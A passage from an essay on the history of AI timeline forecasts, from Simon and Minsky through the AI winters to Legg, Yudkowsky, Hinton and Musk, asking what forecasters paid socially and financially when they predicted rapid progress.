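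In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date the prediction to 1965 because he reprinted the essay in a book that year. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early predictions for Open Philanthropy, thinks people commonly exaggerate the hype of the period. He points out that Simon still expected humans to hold many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, because machines would have less of an advantage there. But Simon was very confident about what machines would be able to do, and elsewhere in 1960 he wrote that in much less than 25 years they could take over "any and all human functions in organizations".

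Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted in 1967 that researchers would largely work out how to build artificial intelligence "within a generation". In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years".

Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still maintained that Darrach had made it up. Darrach was certainly careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot as fit to roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky said his real view at the time had been that an intelligent machine might take four to 400 years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions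 still lists the *Life* quotation as Minsky's, which may be hurting his reputation even though he may not have said it.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had a similar problem with the press. His perceptron was an early neural network, and in 1958 it could learn to tell marks on the left of a card from marks on the right. That July, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

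Most of their colleagues expected slower progress. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% thought computers would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

### Prizes for the forecasters

The historian Thomas Haigh observes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that four of the first ten people to receive the Turing Award were AI specialists. Minsky received his in 1969 and John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, in 1971. Those two awards are weak evidence that wrong forecasts were forgiven, because the generation Minsky had allowed for his forecast had hardly begun. Newell and Simon's award is better evidence, because they received it in 1975, eight years after the deadline for their chess forecast had passed. The citation, reprinted with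 their award lecture in Newell and Simon (1976), praised their contributions to AI, the psychology of human thought and list processing, a programming technique.

Three years later Simon won the Nobel prize in economics. The recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki calls the winning research "nearly forgotten work he had done decades before". Like Newcomb's astronomy, that research had nothing to do with the failed forecast. Nobody can say whether Simon would have had more influence if he had given computers forty years to win at chess, but the forecast didn't keep him from reaching the top of two professions.

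Forecasters could also postpone their predicted dates. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass human intelligence and transform science in 1978. By 1970 he had changed the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. The change did not visibly harm his standing, and he was among the experts whose views informed an official review of British AI research in 1972.

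Rosenblatt fared worse. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not perform certain tasks. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites, funding for research on them soon dwindled to almost nothing. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, long before neural networks came to dominate AI. His approach lost its funding because of that mathematical result, and perhaps also because Minsky and the other three laureates all favored the rival approach, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Extravagant promises can't explain the difference, since Minsky had promised at least as much and his approach kept most of its funding.

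### Translation by machine

Machine translation researchers suffered the heaviest early losses. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen Russian sentences, and the project's leader, Léon Dostert, said the problem might be solved for important subjects within three to five years. A decade later, three federal agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences what their funding was producing. The Academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in *Language and Machines* (1966) that nobody had produced a usable machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that it saw no prospect of anyone doing so soon.

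The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences alongside recent output and said the old ones were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison unfair, because the 1954 program handled only sentences its builders had prepared for, while the later systems had to handle whatever text they were given. The demonstration that had raised expectations in 1954 made more ambitious work look like a decline in 1966.

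The committee would have had good reasons to recommend cuts even if nobody had promised anything. Washington had plenty of translators, with about 500 registered at the employment service there and no requests for a full-time one. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver an edited translation, while outside contractors took at least 65. Unedited machine output took about twice as long to read, so paying a human translator was cheaper for a document with more than 20 readers.

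According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. But some of the decline came earlier. The projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had already closed, and Georgetown's had received no funding since 1963. A group at the University of Texas continued after the report, until 1975.

The reputational damage extended beyond the cuts. Nelson (1967), in a news report for *Science*, wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". Before publication, reviewers at the Academy feared that the report would also end support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, including work by people who had never promised a translating machine. They had the committee's chairman, John Pierce, write a separate plea for the field, and he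 recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

### Lighthill and the Edinburgh laboratory

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a review of AI from James Lighthill, a mathematician who had never worked in the field. His two-month survey appeared in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and the building of general-purpose robots, which was supposed to link the other two. He found the results in automation and brain modeling respectable but disappointing. The robot work discouraged him so much that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

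Lighthill was unusually direct about how failed forecasts affected his judgment of the field. He wrote that publicized predictions had gone beyond what most researchers in the field expected, and that the predictions' "lamentable failure" had added to these researchers' embarrassment. He considered ignoring the old predictions and judging the field only by its achievements, but decided against it, partly because respected scientists were still writing to him in 1972 that machines might have all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s.

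His technical complaint, which did not concern promises, was that the number of ways to combine facts grows explosively as a program's store of knowledge increases, so methods that worked on a tabletop of colored blocks failed on anything larger. He thought that programs worked only when their authors had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. He also noted that ordinary engineering was doing well without AI, citing a British system that landed aircraft more safely than pilots did.

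The council may also have known what conclusion it wanted. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that it steered Lighthill early on. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Michie's group wanted an expensive American computer and was also breaking up. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, describes quarrels over equipment and administrative work, and the psychologist Richard Gregory, one of the group's leaders, had left in 1970. If the council had already decided to cut funding, the failed predictions gave it a respectable public reason.

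Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and Michie is the clearest case of an optimist who suffered personally. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote with some satisfaction that AI at Edinburgh had flourished once "Michie moved to the sidelines", and that Michie had just accepted early retirement. Lighthill was defending his own report, and the quarrels in the department might have pushed Michie aside even without the report. But Michie remained active in the field, and in 1983 he helped to found the Turing Institute, an AI research center in Glasgow.

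### How much did the predictions cost the field?

American funding became harder to get in the same years, but for a different reason. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, from paying for work without a direct military purpose, because it worried that the military had too much power over university research. The restriction would have hurt the big AI laboratories even if their founders had made no predictions.

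The field did not shrink either. Haigh found that SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, grew from 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Students and young researchers evidently did not regard AI as a disgrace, although joining a society takes little commitment and a growing group can still be short of money. Funding pressure probably hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and their members later wrote the memoirs.

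Fields are not always punished for hype. Haigh notes that researchers in computer graphics and databases also made overly optimistic predictions in these years, but nobody remembers those predictions as a scandal because the technology eventually caught up. AI's sponsors were reacting to a gap between promises and results, which either smaller promises or better results would have closed. We therefore can't say how much of the cuts the forecasts caused. The forecasts were the stated grievance in Britain, a background irritation in the machine translation review, and nearly irrelevant to the act of Congress.

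The forecasts may also have attracted much of the money that the field later lost. Early AI produced little it could sell, so its leaders had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Patrick Winston, who succeeded Minsky as head of the MIT laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If AI's leaders had honestly forecast forty or fifty years of hard work, the field might have avoided its later humiliation because it would have had few grants to lose.

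This arrangement gave individual forecasters little reason to be cautious. Simon's laboratory benefited from the attention his predictions attracted, while everyone who worked on AI shared any loss of trust, including the 42% who had expected the job to take more than half a century. In the threshold model, the forecaster's own penalty, P, was only a fraction of the damage a wrong forecast about progress could do.

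### Smaller claims and other names

Researchers eventually began to criticize each other's work. Drew McDermott, a young AI researcher, wrote in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He ridiculed colleagues who gave programs grand names, such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which solved puzzles, and then mistook the name for an achievement. According to Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he also ridiculed researchers who find the flaws in one version of a program and behave as though the improved version already exists. McDermott closed by explaining that "to say anything good about anyone is beyond the scope of this paper", and he admitted to the same faults himself.

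McDermott's harshness did him no obvious harm. By 1984 he was at Yale and chairing a panel at the field's main American conference, later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Companies were then investing heavily in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow subject. McDermott spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. According to *A History of AI*, he asked the audience to imagine that within five years the big strategic projects had come to nothing and the startups had all failed. The panel introduced the phrase "AI winter", and a real one began in the late 1980s. Communications of the ACM describes it as a two-decade slump. Most of the excitement had been about expert systems rather than human-level intelligence, so the slump was not a delayed reaction to Simon's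 and Minsky's predictions.

Public forecasts of human-level AI became rare. Muehlhauser reports that a search for published individual predictions found only three from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The search was far from complete, and researchers may have stopped making predictions because they had learned how hard the problem was rather than because they feared ridicule. Winston's remark and McDermott's panel suggest that embarrassment was at least part of the reason.

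Some people stopped using the field's name. In 2005 the journalist John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* that at AI's low point, computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of seeming like "wild-eyed dreamers". When British funders returned to the subject in 1982, they called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems". But a new name need not be a sign of shame. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had joined Michie's department to study the mind, coined "cognitive science" in his reply to Lighthill and preferred it for the rest of his career. According to Bushell, Longuet-Higgins had always regarded AI as a tool for understanding the brain, so the new name described his work. Researchers were later similarly reluctant to talk about AGI.

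### The philosopher who lost at chess

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, where Minsky had his laboratory. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that people see what matters in a situation without working through explicit rules. He therefore expected programs built from such rules to do well on simple problems and then get stuck. He was predicting stagnation only for the methods of the day, and he did so with two years left in Simon's ten-year forecast.

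Dreyfus used chess as an example, writing that no program could yet play even decent amateur chess and that a ten-year-old had beaten Newell and Simon's program. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a new program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, and lost. AI researchers were delighted, and their newsletter ran a headline pointing out that the machine could beat Dreyfus. He protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers could not improve. The protest was fair, but his wording was easy to misread. Muehlhauser finds that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques then in use.

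The deadline for Simon and Newell's forecast passed in the year of that game, with no computer close to the world championship, yet Dreyfus was the one ridiculed at MIT. Papert wrote a long memo accusing him of a series of fallacies. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, recalled being the only member of the AI community who would be seen eating lunch with him. Most AI researchers never answered his arguments, and according to Muehlhauser, those who did often misrepresented them.

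Muehlhauser expected to side with the critics of Dreyfus's 1965 paper, but after reading it he thought Dreyfus had been largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Haigh credits Dreyfus and Weizenbaum with helping to shift the field in the 1970s from methods of reasoning toward ways of representing knowledge. But Deep Blue became the best chess player in the world mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, without anything like the human feel for the board that Dreyfus had stressed. Today's language models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so they undercut his looser remarks about digital computers but not his criticism of the old methods.

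Among AI researchers, Dreyfus's reputation suffered more in the late 1960s for a mostly sound judgment than Simon's did for a plainly wrong one. Dreyfus's career still advanced. He moved to Berkeley in 1968, expanded the paper into a well-known book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and later became president of a division of the American Philosophical Association. Philosophers, who had no stake in AI's success, decided whether he got jobs and honors.

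Predicting a stall was probably also not why AI researchers disliked Dreyfus. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that existing computers worked very little like brains, and that translation and pattern recognition might need a different kind of machine. He remained one of the most revered people in computing. McDermott mocked his colleagues by name, and they still let him run their panel. Unlike Dreyfus, both men were insiders, and neither had compared the field to alchemy.

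Lighthill was as much an outsider as Dreyfus and did far more damage, and he later led University College London. Some of his judgments proved wrong, such as his 1972 statement that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach". In 1986 a trade newsletter headlined its interview with him with his claim that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

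## What does it cost to say that human-level AI is near?

Simon and Minsky predicted human-level AI when their field was young and well funded. After the slump that began in the late 1980s, researchers who made similar predictions risked ridicule long before anyone could know whether they were right. By the early 2000s, some of them called their goal *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Short timelines* is the view that AGI or something similarly powerful is likely within a few years.

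### Rolled eyes

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. In the company's podcast, *DeepMind* (2022), Legg recalled that ten or twelve years earlier, people in the field had considered AGI "lunatic fringe". Several researchers rolled their eyes and walked away when he brought it up, and some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

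In 2023 Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, he had first estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He published the forecast in 2011 and did not change it. He said Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, "thought I was pretty crazy". In 2023 both began predicting human-level AI within five to 20 years. By then Legg had put up with 12 years of disbelief over a published forecast whose date has still not arrived.

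Hassabis recalled in 2022 that raising money had been very hard in 2010, and that well-known AI researchers at MIT thought he was mad to expect much from systems that learn. DeepMind's founders stopped mentioning their goal to their professors, who would have thought they had "committed career suicide". A profile carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes Hassabis stalling on a conference stage in August 2010 before he could say "AGI".

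Sam Altman tells a similar story about OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that in 2014 "people were afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI project. In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*, he says OpenAI announced AGI as its goal when "you weren't allowed to say that". In a transcript at The Singju Post, he recalls that the founders nearly decided against starting the company because AGI "sounded crazy". But he also mentions DeepMind's lead and the many promising startups he could have worked on instead, so embarrassment was only one obstacle.

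These accounts come from people who succeeded, and founders enjoy recalling that everyone doubted them. Reporters seldom interview people who announced an AGI project in 2005 and failed. The stigma was also milder than these accounts suggest. Legg won a prize for his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", and DeepMind found backers before Google bought it in 2014.

The founders even found the ridicule useful. Hassabis was pleased to hear that his elders thought he was mad, because it meant he had few competitors. Legg talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive, partly to see how they reacted. People who expected to own part of a successful company could tolerate some mockery. A graduate student hoping for a university post might have lost much more, but would not have been interviewed about it on a podcast.

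The threshold model can include a penalty that arrives before the outcome. In the running example, with penalties of 8 and 3 units, the threshold for predicting progress was 73%. If colleagues' ridicule immediately adds a penalty of 2 units, whether or not the forecast comes true, the threshold rises to 10/11, or 91%. If the ridicule adds 3 units, the threshold reaches 100%, and no degree of confidence makes predicting progress worthwhile.

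### Smoke in the room

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that people fail to prepare for AGI largely because they are afraid of looking foolish.

He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When the researchers used groups of three real students, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while watching the others, so each saw only other people who looked calm.

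Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. People still leave when they hear one because they know nobody will laugh at them for it. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Every sign of its approach would be open to argument, so anyone who said it was near would risk looking silly.

Yudkowsky's main evidence about AI researchers came from a conference panel. Most of the famous panelists agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He stood up and asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered tentatively. One named putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other named a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.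 The best programs then scored 50% to 60%, and the panelist did not expect 80% within two years. Within months, researchers had reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had been saying what their audience approved of, without having any model of future progress. Their silence fits that account. But someone who sincerely expected AGI in 2060 might have hesitated too, because naming a specific limit is much harder than saying that AGI is decades away, and a forecaster who names one can be embarrassed within two years.

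Some of Yudkowsky's historical examples suggest that people can predict a long wait for reasons other than fear of ridicule. In 1901 Wilbur Wright, with no audience to impress, told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Neither man could yet see how to do it. Many AI researchers who gave distant dates were probably just as sincere.

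A survey that Yudkowsky cites supports this. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented at two leading AI conferences in 2015 about when machines would surpass people. Researchers asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Those asked about automating every occupation gave the same chance within 121 years, although the questions are nearly equivalent. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that the researchers could not make an estimate but knew which answer was socially desirable. The gap does suggest that their opinions were unsettled, which may have made them easy for colleagues to sway. But they were answering a survey, not speaking in public, and even their shorter estimate was 44 years, so most of them evidently weren't hiding a belief that AGI was close.

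Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about whether they conceal their timelines or fear the consequences of stating them. A survey could test for concealment by asking a random half of its sample for a forecast of human-level AI to be published under their own names, and the other half for an anonymous forecast. If the stigma worked as Yudkowsky described, such a survey in 2017 should have found later dates in the named group, though in some workplaces today it might find earlier ones.

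### The suit on the sinking ship

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of research on AI risk, of putting its money and prestige behind timelines that were too long. He pointed to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, that gave a median date of about 2050 for *transformative AI*, meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra reached that date by estimating how much computation such AI would need, partly by comparing it with biological brains. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI's chances of getting a grant would depend on views like Cotra's.

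He compared the situation to a sinking ship. You are shouting at passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen, when someone in a much more expensive suit declares that, by expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink as early as next week. On this view, a respectable forecast of a distant date can do harm even if nobody punishes people for naming an earlier one, because it gives listeners a reason to ignore those who do.

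Yudkowsky asked people who knew Open Philanthropy to contradict him, and several tried. One, a researcher who had worked at an academic center it funded, agreed that "about 30 years" was a fair summary of the organization's view in 2020 but doubted that this view had much effect on grants for technical research. People who are unsure when AGI will arrive usually prepare for the early dates, because they have more influence over what happens then. Another person cited a 2016 statement in which Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of AGI before 2036 above 10% and said that he would otherwise have given the subject lower priority.

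The same researcher had once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion about AI. The staff member declined to give one because they did not want grantees to adopt the funder's beliefs. But Yudkowsky thought researchers would know without asking "where their bread is buttered", and that people willing to say the right things would be more likely to get grants in the first place. Neither side had evidence on how many applicants changed what they wrote.

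One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisors. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get into, but not that it was dangerous. This is the clearest account of anyone hiding short timelines, but the hosts' stated motive was to avoid starting a race, not to avoid ridicule. People may prefer to give the nobler of two reasons, though, and one attendee's memory from seven years earlier can't settle which mattered more.

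The commenters also discussed whether Open Philanthropy had held back reports that pointed to earlier dates. Tom Davidson's study of how fast AI might advance, which implied a shorter wait than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT made the subject respectable. A defender replied that such reports routinely took more than a year, including outside review, and that a timid bureaucracy could not have noticed the change in opinion and reversed itself in two months. Someone who had helped with the report said that its basic model existed by December 2021 and that the text was nearly final well before ChatGPT. ChatGPT was therefore not the reason the staff adopted the report's conclusions, although some of them may still have been glad to wait before publishing.

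MIRI itself may have lost grant money because of its reputation. One commenter passed on a rumor that when Open Philanthropy staff interviewed academics about funding AI research, the academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and the staff feared for their own credibility. The commenter also said that Open Philanthropy's report on a grant to MIRI described a possible range of $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that Open Philanthropy chose the minimum because of the signal a larger sum would send. If so, MIRI's reputation cost it up to $1 million. Its early dates for human-level AI can't explain the whole loss, since academics may have objected to its research methods or its predictions of doom.

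Cotra's report, which Yudkowsky blames for crowding out short timelines, also helped Daniel Kokotajlo argue for them. A commenter remembered a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the case for ten-year timelines and said that he stood on Cotra's shoulders. He could keep much of Cotra's method and change the assumptions. A forecaster with an unpopular date may be taken more seriously for correcting a respectable report than for starting from scratch.

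Judging by these replies, Open Philanthropy gave more prestige to a distant date for human-level AI than to an early one, while spending much of its money on the chance that the early date was right. The replies weaken Yudkowsky's complaint about funding more than his complaint about prestige.

### A bias toward short timelines?

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, argued in the 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that the rewards favored people who said AGI was near. Someone asking for a large sum has to promise a result worth that much, and research on AI looks more valuable if AGI is possible soon. Taylor's example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain by 2019. According to Taylor, his Human Brain Project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, but no one has yet built such a simulation.

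Taylor thought that fear of rivals had the same effect. During the Cold War, the US Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had more missiles, which justified building more American ones. Similarly, people who believe that another company or country is about to build AGI can justify spending more to build it first. They can also justify discussing their plans in private, which keeps outsiders from checking whether the threat is real.

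Third, the essay argued that AI researchers punish doubters. They had shunned Dreyfus, and Taylor saw Gary Marcus being treated similarly, whose critics attacked his manner more than his arguments. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Facebook, told Marcus to stop "making a career of criticizing" deep learning without offering practical alternatives.

Taylor used "scam" to mean a system that can mislead people even if nobody in it is consciously lying. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that the word implied fraud, and said that one could write an equally convincing essay about bias toward long timelines. He added that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of those Taylor criticized were professors, so the profit motive did not explain much. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities also gain from alarming claims,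 because a dangerous new technology leads people to seek their advice.

Other commenters said that Taylor had the field's prevailing opinion backward. Researchers who remembered the AI winters worried that another burst of hype would end in lost funding, so they treated distant dates as the scientifically respectable ones. LeCun kept telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away. AI researchers had attacked Dreyfus for doubting that AGI was near, but one commenter thought they attacked Marcus for suggesting that serious researchers believed it was. If so, the attacks on Marcus may be evidence against Taylor, because they would show that researchers found short timelines embarrassing.

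One reply pointed out that researchers could get most of the rewards without the ridicule by saying that AGI was unrealistic or very far away but that narrower kinds of AI would soon transform industry. That forecast attracts money and doesn't require them to think hard about what AGI would do. Taylor accepted that there was also pressure to predict mainstream dates but thought the pressure to predict early ones deserved attention, citing a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

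Taylor and these critics were mostly describing different audiences. In the running example, funding lowered the threshold to 36% and colleagues' ridicule raised it to 91%, so someone who thinks AGI is 70% likely by some date would gain by promising it to investors and denying it to colleagues. But DeepMind's founders struggled to raise money in 2010, so investors didn't always reward predictions of early dates. Taylor's argument fits 2019 better, because a decade of progress had made AI fashionable by then.

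A commenter returned to the discussion six years later and admitted having badly underestimated AI's practical effects. The commenter wrote that the enthusiasts, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that most people underrated AI. That doesn't refute Taylor's claim about incentives, since a biased forecaster can still be right.

### Pessimistic in San Francisco

In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that people might not feel able to say AGI was ten years away until "very soon before the end". Many now say it freely. Hannah Fry opened an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast with Legg by observing that everyone seems to be saying AGI is coming. Yudkowsky credits ChatGPT with breaking the "logjam" in discussing the subject. Either AGI is very close, or he was too pessimistic and a sign short of AGI was enough to make the subject respectable.

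Legg's dates have hardly moved, but people now receive them very differently. He distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he gave minimal AGI an even chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. He can say so openly as the chief AGI scientist of one of the world's largest companies. By 2023, about 600 employees of the company's AI laboratory, roughly a quarter of its staff, had joined an AGI discussion group he started.

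In San Francisco, it may now be more embarrassing to predict that AGI is far off than that it is near. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an interview that AGI was about a decade away. He then wrote on X that this forecast was five to ten times as pessimistic as what one would hear at an AI house party in the city, but still optimistic compared with the views of people who dismiss AI. Most of the panel that Yudkowsky questioned would have found a ten-year forecast reckless.

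The same report can also seem too cautious to some readers and too bold to others. In a 2020 Open Philanthropy report, which Yudkowsky considers far too conservative, Cotra predicted that training a single AI system would cost $1 billion by 2025. A participant in the 2025 dispute noted that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, chosen for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. The superforecasters had no obvious need to please AI researchers, and they expected much slower growth than Open Philanthropy did.

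People who gave distant dates now have to defend them before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. In the 2025 dispute, one commenter objected that Yudkowsky was treating everyone who had expected AGI in 2050 as a fool. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's remarks implied a date between 2028 and 2030. The commenter gave only about a 55% chance that AI would be able to run the economy without people by 2037, and argued that if it takes longer than that, Cotra's date will have been better.

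## What have recent forecasters of rapid progress paid when they were wrong?

Forecasts of rapid AI progress have been reaching their deadlines for several years. When one misses its deadline, nobody can yet say whether the predicted ability will arrive late or the forecast was false because the forecaster misunderstood something.

### Stop training radiologists

When Geoffrey Hinton gave his advice about radiologists at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* worked out that even the longer period ended in November 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers Hinton's extraordinary confidence. Two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton,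 were on stage with Hinton and did not object.

Hinton was wrong about radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of working radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, that employers can't find enough of them, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

Hinton was closer to right about the reading of scans. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 200 cases in which a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best of 16 AI models scored 758. The scoring penalizes confident mistakes, and many of the models made a lot of them. On accuracy alone, the best model nearly matched the radiologists. In the first version of the test, released in September 2025, radiologists were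 right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%. The headline of 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) says Hinton was wrong, but it also reports the first general-purpose imaging AI to reach expert level, which would partly support his forecast.

Hinton has corrected his forecast about radiologists more than once. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he told the *New York Times* he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He went further in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he calls it "a bad prediction" and describes two mistakes. He had not foreseen that cheaper readings would lead to more scans, and he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people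 and only interpreted images. Faster progress in AI would not have fixed either mistake, so he was wrong about radiologists' jobs themselves and wrong only about the timing for image analysis.

Despite the error, Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics, three years after his five-year deadline passed. People have teased him about the forecast for a decade, and AuntMinnie calls it "completely off the mark", but interviewers still want his predictions. In the Big Technology interview, he went on to say that AI would replace everyone who works in a call center. Commenting on his correction, The Decoder said that few such forecasters "are ever held accountable".

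Wrong forecasts about radiology may have hurt medical students more than they hurt Hinton. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* reports that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency places in 2020 because students thought the career too risky, though the specialty had always been fiercely competitive. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. But the doctor also recalls that the late 2010s were full of articles announcing the end of radiology, so nobody can tell how many students Hinton himself put off.

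### Musk's dates

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Three weeks later Jin reported him as saying that AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest (Jin, 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*).

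The newer forecasts have at least a year left. The forecast for 2025 is hard to grade because computers have been "smarter" than people in some ways for decades. Gary Marcus made this point at the time, according to Quartz. On most readings, the forecast is already about a year late. The best AI agent still fails at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) accuses Musk of quietly moving the old date from 2025 to 2027, and reporters of letting him. Marcus's main example is an article in *The Information* that relayed Musk's forecasts about humanoid robots without evaluating them or checking how his earlier dates had turned out. Marcus writes that political reporters question people's motives and records all the time, but technology reporters seldom do. He argues that Musk has no reason to stop if the forecasts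 raise the price of his shares and nobody challenges him.

Marcus admits a few exceptions. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, challenged Musk in an interview, and Ronan Farrow challenged Sam Altman in *The New Yorker*. There are others, such as Quartz, which published a list of Musk's failed predictions, and *Fortune*, which in June 2026 called him "known for his rosy predictions". So Musk has a reputation for unreliable dates, but he hasn't visibly lost money or an audience because of it. The same *Fortune* article describes him as a "newly minted trillionaire", just after his rocket company SpaceX went public. His investors may believe his forecasts about AI, or they may ignore them and invest because of the rockets.

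Musk has also moved his predicted dates both earlier and later. In 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Someone who has given that many dates will probably be able to point to an accurate one eventually.

A handful of articles can't establish that the press is easier on optimists than on skeptics. That would require a sample of news stories about both kinds of forecast and a count of how many mention the forecaster's record. Luu's account of Ed Zitron suggests that plenty of people repeat a skeptic's claims without checking them, too.

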